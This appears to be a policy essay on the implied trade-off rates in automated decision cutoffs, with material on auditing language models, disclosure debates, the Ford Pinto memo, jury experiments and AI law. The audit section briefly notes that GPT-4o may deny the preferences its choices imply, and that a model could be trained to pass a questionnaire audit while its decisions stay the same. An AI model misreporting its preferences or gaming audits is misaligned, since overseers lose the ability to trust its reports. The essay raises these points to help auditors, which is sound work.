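A language model has an operating cutoff even if nobody wrote one down. To find the cutoff of a hospital's model that approves or refuses emergency transfers, an auditor can run past cases through it, sort them by risk using a calibrated score, and find the risk at which the model approves half of them. The auditor then changes only the patient's nationality and repeats the test. If that risk were 6% for one nationality and 8% for the other, the implied exchange rates would be 15.7 and 11.5 needless transfers per needed one. That difference would be worth correcting, though it is far smaller than a rate of ten lives for one.

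The test has to use the system as the hospital runs it, with the same instructions, model version and reasoning setting, since each can change the answer. The cases should come from the hospital's records, so that the cutoff lies within the range of risks that occur in practice and the auditor doesn't have to extrapolate a curve to find it. If the hospital puts several patients in one prompt, the auditor should shuffle their order and report how often that changes who gets the bed, instead of only averaging the results across orders.

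Refusals need separate treatment. The *AI Values Dashboard* drops them, which makes sense for a ranking of companies, but a model that declines to judge a transfer still affects the patient. If a refusal sends the case to a nurse, the cutoff is a choice between approval and a nurse's decision, just as Meta's 95% line is a choice between a ban and a surcharge. An auditor who ignored the nurse would get the exchange rate wrong. The final decision can also differ from the model's advice, so the records should show both.

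A gap between groups may come from the model's beliefs rather than the weight it gives each group, as with a judge who misjudges risk. For example, the model's training text might suggest that treatment works less well for one nationality, so the auditor would need separate evidence of how much each group gains from a transfer. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute for that evidence, because GPT-4o may deny the preferences its choices imply.

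Developers can also train a model to answer such questions differently. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played six citizens for each question. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. They tested it only on choices between described outcomes and on open questions like the one about the painting, so it is unknown whether its decisions about patients or claims would have changed as much. A developer could train a model this way and pass a questionnaire audit without changing which transfers the model approves.

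## Whether the rates should be stated openly

The methods described so far recover exchange rates that operators left unstated. An operator could publish its rate instead. A bank could announce, for example, that it will block up to nine honest payments to stop one fraud. Some economists and lawyers have long wanted governments to state their rates openly. Others think certain trade-offs are better left unstated, and juries have punished carmakers for writing one down.

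### What openness would bring

A hospital that spends $1 million per death averted on one alert and $20 million on another could save more lives with the same money. Tengs and Graham calculated that the same is true of the country as a whole. But nobody is likely to propose moving the money while both prices are hidden in cutoffs. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000) that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example of it, so vivid risks get too much attention and dull ones too little. He added that a written account of costs and benefits helps correct this.

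Stating a rate also lets people without technical training object to it. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, describes how EPA tested a 37% lower VSL for people over 65 in its analysis of Clear Skies, an air pollution plan, and dropped it after the public protested against the "senior discount". If the analysts had instead lowered their forecast of deaths among older people by 37%, the total would have changed by the same amount, but few people outside the agency would have noticed.

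The third argument concerns discrimination. A manager who turns down an applicant can say that someone else seemed a better fit, and a court may struggle to check this. Whoever builds a hiring algorithm has to specify which outcome it predicts, which data it learns from and where the cutoff lies. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019) that this specificity makes discrimination easier to detect and exposes trade-offs between competing values. They add that these benefits are not automatic. An employer that keeps no record of its choices, or refuses to disclose them, is as hard to question as the manager.

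Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, make a similar point about government. A law can require officials to protect the public and respect liberty without saying how much of one is worth how much of the other. Automating the decision may expose the conflict between them, because programmers need a definite objective. But Coyle (2020), in *The Tensions Between Explainable AI and Good Public Policy*, argues that law and regulation can't be reduced to clearly stated goals for an algorithm, so agencies that use one need to be open about how they govern it.

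### Goods that people refuse to price

Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that life, health and nature have no meaningful price. They think a dollar figure leaves out what matters most about a death, including whether the victim agreed to the risk and whether someone else profited from it. They want officials to consider lives and costs together, each in its own terms, and make a judgement.

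Refusing to put a price on life can lead an agency to undervalue it. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on warning workers about hazardous chemicals. According to Viscusi, the agency considered lives too sacred to value, so it counted only the "cost of death", meaning lost earnings and medical bills. By that measure the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. The government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute, and he substituted a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $3 million, about ten times the agency's figure. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

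This doesn't refute Ackerman and Heinzerling, because an agency that followed their advice would not have used lost earnings either. They also object mainly to expressing harms in money, which many exchange rates don't do. When officials weigh lives against costs without a formula, their decisions still imply a rate. The remaining objection is about how people use the number. An official who learns that the last rule cost $5 million per life saved may reject the next one at $6 million, although nobody decided that a life was worth $5 million.

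### Outrage at the trade itself

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react to such trades. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for a boy's liver transplant. The alternative was to save another sick boy in one version, and to keep $1 million for the hospital's other needs in the other. The researchers also varied what the administrator chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

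Participants thought better of a decision-maker who deliberated over which of two boys to save, but when the choice was between a boy and money, they thought worse of him the longer he deliberated, even if he finally saved the boy. Tetlock calls the choice between a boy and money a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against a secular one. An operator that publishes a price for a life is admitting to the kind of deliberation that these participants condemned.

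The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to explain that the hospital's $1 million could pay for other patients' care. This turns a choice between a boy and money into something closer to a choice between two patients. Many rates in this field already compare one harm to people with another, as when Stevenson and Mayson ask how many days in jail are as bad as an assault. But a company with a bad case can also use this reframing by saying, truthfully or not, that the money it saved went towards other safety measures, so it should have to show where the money went.

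### Choices that societies prefer to blur

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt offer a deeper defence of concealment in *Tragic Choices* (1978). When a society can't save everyone, any open rule for choosing who lives will violate some value the society wants to keep. Societies therefore use methods that hide the choice, such as lotteries, markets, or juries that don't have to give reasons. Each method's flaws eventually become obvious, and the society moves to another. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle chose which patients would receive kidney dialysis, and the public was appalled to learn that it considered their income and churchgoing. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it.

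That case can also support openness, since publicity helped to expose a bad rule and a better one followed. But Congress avoided the choice by spending more, which isn't always possible. When it isn't, concealing the rates might protect people's valuable belief that their society will not put a price on them.

The argument is much weaker for a company's cutoff. A jury's unspoken reasons leave no record, but a cutoff is stored in a file that a lawyer or a leaker can find. The ignorance is also one-sided, because a bank's engineers know the cutoff and its customers do not, whereas Calabresi and Bobbitt describe a society that avoids looking at its own choices.

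In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein himself gives a reason for leaving some things unsaid: people who disagree about fundamental values can often agree on a particular result, and insisting on a shared theory could destroy that agreement. The staff who accepted Kaiser's 8% alert cutoff are an example. One nurse may have been thinking about patients and another about workload, and asking them to agree on the value of a missed deterioration might have prolonged the argument for months.

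This is a good argument against demanding one official reason for every rate, but it doesn't justify hiding the number. Kaiser can publish 11.5 without saying why each staff member accepted it. Sunstein also argues that people with very different moral theories can support cost-benefit analysis for the same reason they can support a particular result.

### Gaming and false precision

A fraudster who knows how a bank scores payments and what its cutoff is can keep each payment's score just below it. The implied rate alone is much less useful. If the bank accepts nine needless blocks per fraud stopped, a fraudster can infer that the cutoff is about 10%, but not what would lower a payment's score. Rules that count offences are easier to exploit. If a small advertiser knew that Meta would block it only after eight strikes, it could safely use up seven.

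Operators can game a published rate as well. Suppose that 10 of every 100 payments a bank blocks at the cutoff are fraudulent, so the true rate is nine honest payments blocked for each fraudulent one. If only 18 of the 90 honest customers complain, and the bank counts only complaints as errors, it can report a rate of 1.8 to one. To catch this, an outsider would need to know how the bank defines an error, and preferably have access to its records.

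False precision has an easier remedy, which is to publish a range instead of dropping the figure, as EPA did for soot. The operator in the earlier calibration example, with 500 past cases, should report the whole interval, from 6.9 to 12.5. The remaining problem is that even an honest range may influence what people later think is reasonable. The clearest evidence of this comes from research on juries.

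### What the Ford Pinto memo said

The most famous published price of a life appears in a 1973 Ford memo about fires caused by leaking fuel. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the memo's central calculation.

| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
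| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

*Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to improve the Pinto because, according to a cost-benefit analysis, the changes weren't profitable. The small car's fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned in a Pinto fire at 13. The judge cut this to $3.5 million.

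Ford's memo was about a proposed federal safety standard, and its heading names the standard's *rollover* test. It covers 12.5 million vehicles, about six times the number of Pintos then on the road. The law professor Gary Schwartz concluded in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo can't show that Ford balanced lives against dollars when it designed the Pinto. The benefits measured in the memo were those to the people in the cars, not Ford's profits.

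Schwartz still thought it plausible that Ford had rejected a set of improvements costing about $9 a car, knowing that more people would die. The appeals court that upheld the reduced award cited a different document, in which Ford engineers recommended delaying safer fuel systems until 1976 to save $20.9 million. Notes to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) give Schwartz's figures on the Pinto's safety record. The car's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7% below in 1976, but its rate of deaths in rear-end crashes with fire was about a fifth higher than that of other small cars. Schwartz warned that this comparison is hard to interpret, partly because it includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine at the back and its fuel tank at the front.

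Sources disagree about where the $200,000 came from. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, traces it to typical court awards for wrongful death, while a teaching note from AGSM, an Australian business school, attributes it to the federal road safety agency. The note's breakdown supports the second account, since $173,000 of the total is lost productivity. Either way, the figure mainly measures lost income, as the workplace safety agency's figure did in 1982.

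Because Ford wrote the figures down, anyone can check them. After subtracting the value of the injuries and vehicle losses avoided, the change cost about $690,000 per death prevented. Viscusi's 1982 estimate of $3 million is roughly $1.4 million in 1973 prices. At that value the benefits come to about $265 million, nearly twice the cost, which reverses the memo's conclusion.

### The penalty for doing the analysis

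*Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) is Viscusi's main study of whether jurors punish a company for the calculation itself. In it, 489 people eligible for jury service each read one version of a written case about a fatal car defect. The company had decided against a safer electrical system that would have cost $400 a vehicle, or $40 million in all, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 each in compensation, and the participants had to decide whether to add punitive damages. Another 206 people read two more versions.

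| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the government's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies improve safety | 76% | $1 million |

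The company that valued lives most highly, using the road safety agency's own figure, faced the largest award. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million acted as an anchor, and that jurors felt they had to exceed it to send a message. Jurors also seem to have paid little attention to whether the decision was reasonable. When the safer design would have cost only $1 million per life and the company had done no analysis, 92% favoured punitive damages and the median award was again $1 million.

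The last version told participants that earlier studies had led to stronger doors and other improvements, and that the company had chosen changes that might save more lives for less money. This choice resembles Tetlock's choice between two boys. This version brought the median award back down to $1 million, although the fall from 85% to 76% could be due to chance because the group had only about 100 people.

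Participants read a page and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear from both sides and deliberate. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar accuses the book that includes this research of "error and overreaching". In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun finds the main result unsurprising given the outcry over the Pinto. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a stated price can provoke people, but weaker evidence of what a jury would award.

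Real verdicts show the same pattern. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel tank fire burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu, though a judge later cut the award to about $1 billion. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo in which an engineer, Edward Ivey, valued a death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Moving the tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi recalculates the benefit as $77 per car, using a value of a statistical life of $7 million in 2000 prices. In 1973 prices the benefit would still be about $20, more than twice the cost.

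Jurors can have good reason to be angry at some of these calculations. A company that compares the cost of a repair with what it expects to pay in lawsuits counts the victims only as a legal expense. In a case over a child's death in a Chrysler minivan, the plaintiffs accused executives of doing this, and the jury awarded $250 million. A company that instead asks what safety is worth to its customers does what courts say they want when they define negligence. But the second kind of company did worst in Viscusi's experiment, so disapproval of the first kind can't be the whole explanation.

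### Why firms leave the number out

Viscusi thinks carmakers stopped doing the analysis because of the verdicts. General Motors commissioned a 315-page report on the faulty ignition switches that led to its 2014 recalls, and he found no economic study of safety in it. The company also told staff to avoid the word "defect". His inference is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial, since a firm may also neglect safety analysis to save effort, or do it in a form that lawyers can keep confidential.

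A firm that writes nothing down still makes the trade-off, but nobody can correct it. An economist could show that the value of a life in the Ford and GM memos was far too low, but in the ignition switch case there was no number to challenge. Companies also have an incentive to leave the rate unstated, which is perverse from the point of view of someone auditing their algorithms. If a hospital supplier documents an exchange rate of 11.5, a plaintiff's lawyer can quote it in court, which can't happen if the supplier sets the cutoff "by engineering judgement".

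Viscusi proposes a safe harbour. If a company followed the government's procedure and used the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL), plaintiffs could not introduce the analysis as evidence, but the company could use it in its own defence. The company would lose this protection if it rejected a safety measure that the analysis showed was worthwhile. In a stronger version, the company would file its analysis with the department, which would review and approve it.

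The stronger version is safer because a company could pass the weaker version's test by underestimating how many people its product would kill. Either version would be harder to apply to a pretrial score or a fraud filter, since no government publishes an official value for a needless night in jail or a wrongly frozen account.

### Four forms of disclosure

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to suspend claims that look fraudulent, with a 10% cutoff. In a year it suspends 5,000 claims, 1,500 of them fraudulent and 3,500 honest, and misses another 2,500 frauds. The agency thinks a correct suspension saves $1,800 and a wrongful one does $200 of harm, which gives a rate of nine to one.

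| What the agency releases | What outsiders learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cutoff and the error counts | A rate of nine at the margin, if the scores are calibrated, and 3,500 people wrongly suspended | People may confuse nine with the average of 2.3 wrongful suspensions per fraud stopped |
| A range, such as five to 15 | The cutoff should lie between about 6% and 17% | A wide range can justify almost any cutoff |
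| The full reasoning | The $1,800, the $200 and where they came from | The $200 becomes a headline or evidence in a lawsuit |
| Everything, but only to a regulator | That somebody has checked | The public has to trust the regulator |

Claimants can dispute the values only if the full reasoning is public. A tenants' group might argue that a suspended claimant often misses the rent, so the harm is $600. That would make the rate three and the cutoff 25%. With only the cutoff and the error counts, the group could say that 3,500 wrongful suspensions are too many, but it could not show which assumption was wrong.

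A public agency should therefore publish its reasoning, because it answers to the people it suspends. As a compromise, a private firm could publish its cutoff or range with the error counts, and give its reasoning to a regulator that can test it against the firm's records. Where a published cutoff would help fraudsters, the firm could publish only the error counts. These counts don't put a price on people, so they should provoke less of the reaction that Tetlock and Viscusi measured, though nobody seems to have tested this on jurors.

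### What the law requires

Current law on automated decisions mostly gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. In February 2025 the EU's top court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused because of an automated credit score. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the "procedure and principles" behind the result, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. European law therefore has a version of regulator-only access.

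The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Learning that a smaller debt would have led to approval might help a customer, but it doesn't reveal how many reliable customers the company turns away to avoid one who won't pay. American credit law has the same gap. Under Regulation B, a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal, and "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not an acceptable one, but the lender does not have to explain why it chose that score.

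The EU's AI Act comes closer, requiring the developer of a high-risk system to document what the system is designed to optimise for and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's technical requirements. Authorities can inspect this file, but the public can't. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

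Colorado has moved away from this approach. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems, including the measures they used to judge performance. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, the state replaced the act with a narrower one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new act drops the impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the new requirements cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. They apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays them.

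The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by the same date, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes. Those rules could require error counts at the cutoff, which would cost a company little if it already tests its system. Otherwise, a company could probably meet a duty to explain a refusal without mentioning the errors it accepted in choosing its cutoff.

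### Who should set the rate

When both harms fall on the same person, that person has the best claim to set the rate. A man considering a prostate biopsy, for example, can choose his own rate. Most automated systems don't allow this, because one cutoff applies to everyone and the two errors fall on different people.

A company has the weakest claim to keeping its rate private when one error loses it money and the other harms outsiders. Meta, for example, loses revenue when it bans a likely fraudster, while users are harmed by the fraudsters it fails to ban. Competition may discipline a bank that blocks too many payments, since its customers can leave, but it probably puts less pressure on Meta, because the people cheated by fraudulent advertisers were never its paying customers.

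Elected bodies have a better claim to set the rate in such cases, but they often avoid the question, as they have in American law on pretrial detention. Public agencies have sometimes set the rate instead, as Philadelphia's probation department did when it judged how much worse one kind of error was than the other. That was more open than leaving the rate to the statisticians, although nobody seems to have consulted the people on probation.

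Surveys can supply some of what is missing, as Stevenson and Mayson's did for jail and crime. They can't settle the matter alone, because the median respondent has no authority over people who disagree, and a majority may undervalue a harm it never expects to suffer. A legislature or regulator could instead set a permitted range after a public consultation that includes people who have suffered each kind of error. The operator would choose a cutoff within that range, record the reason for the choice, and report the errors that followed.
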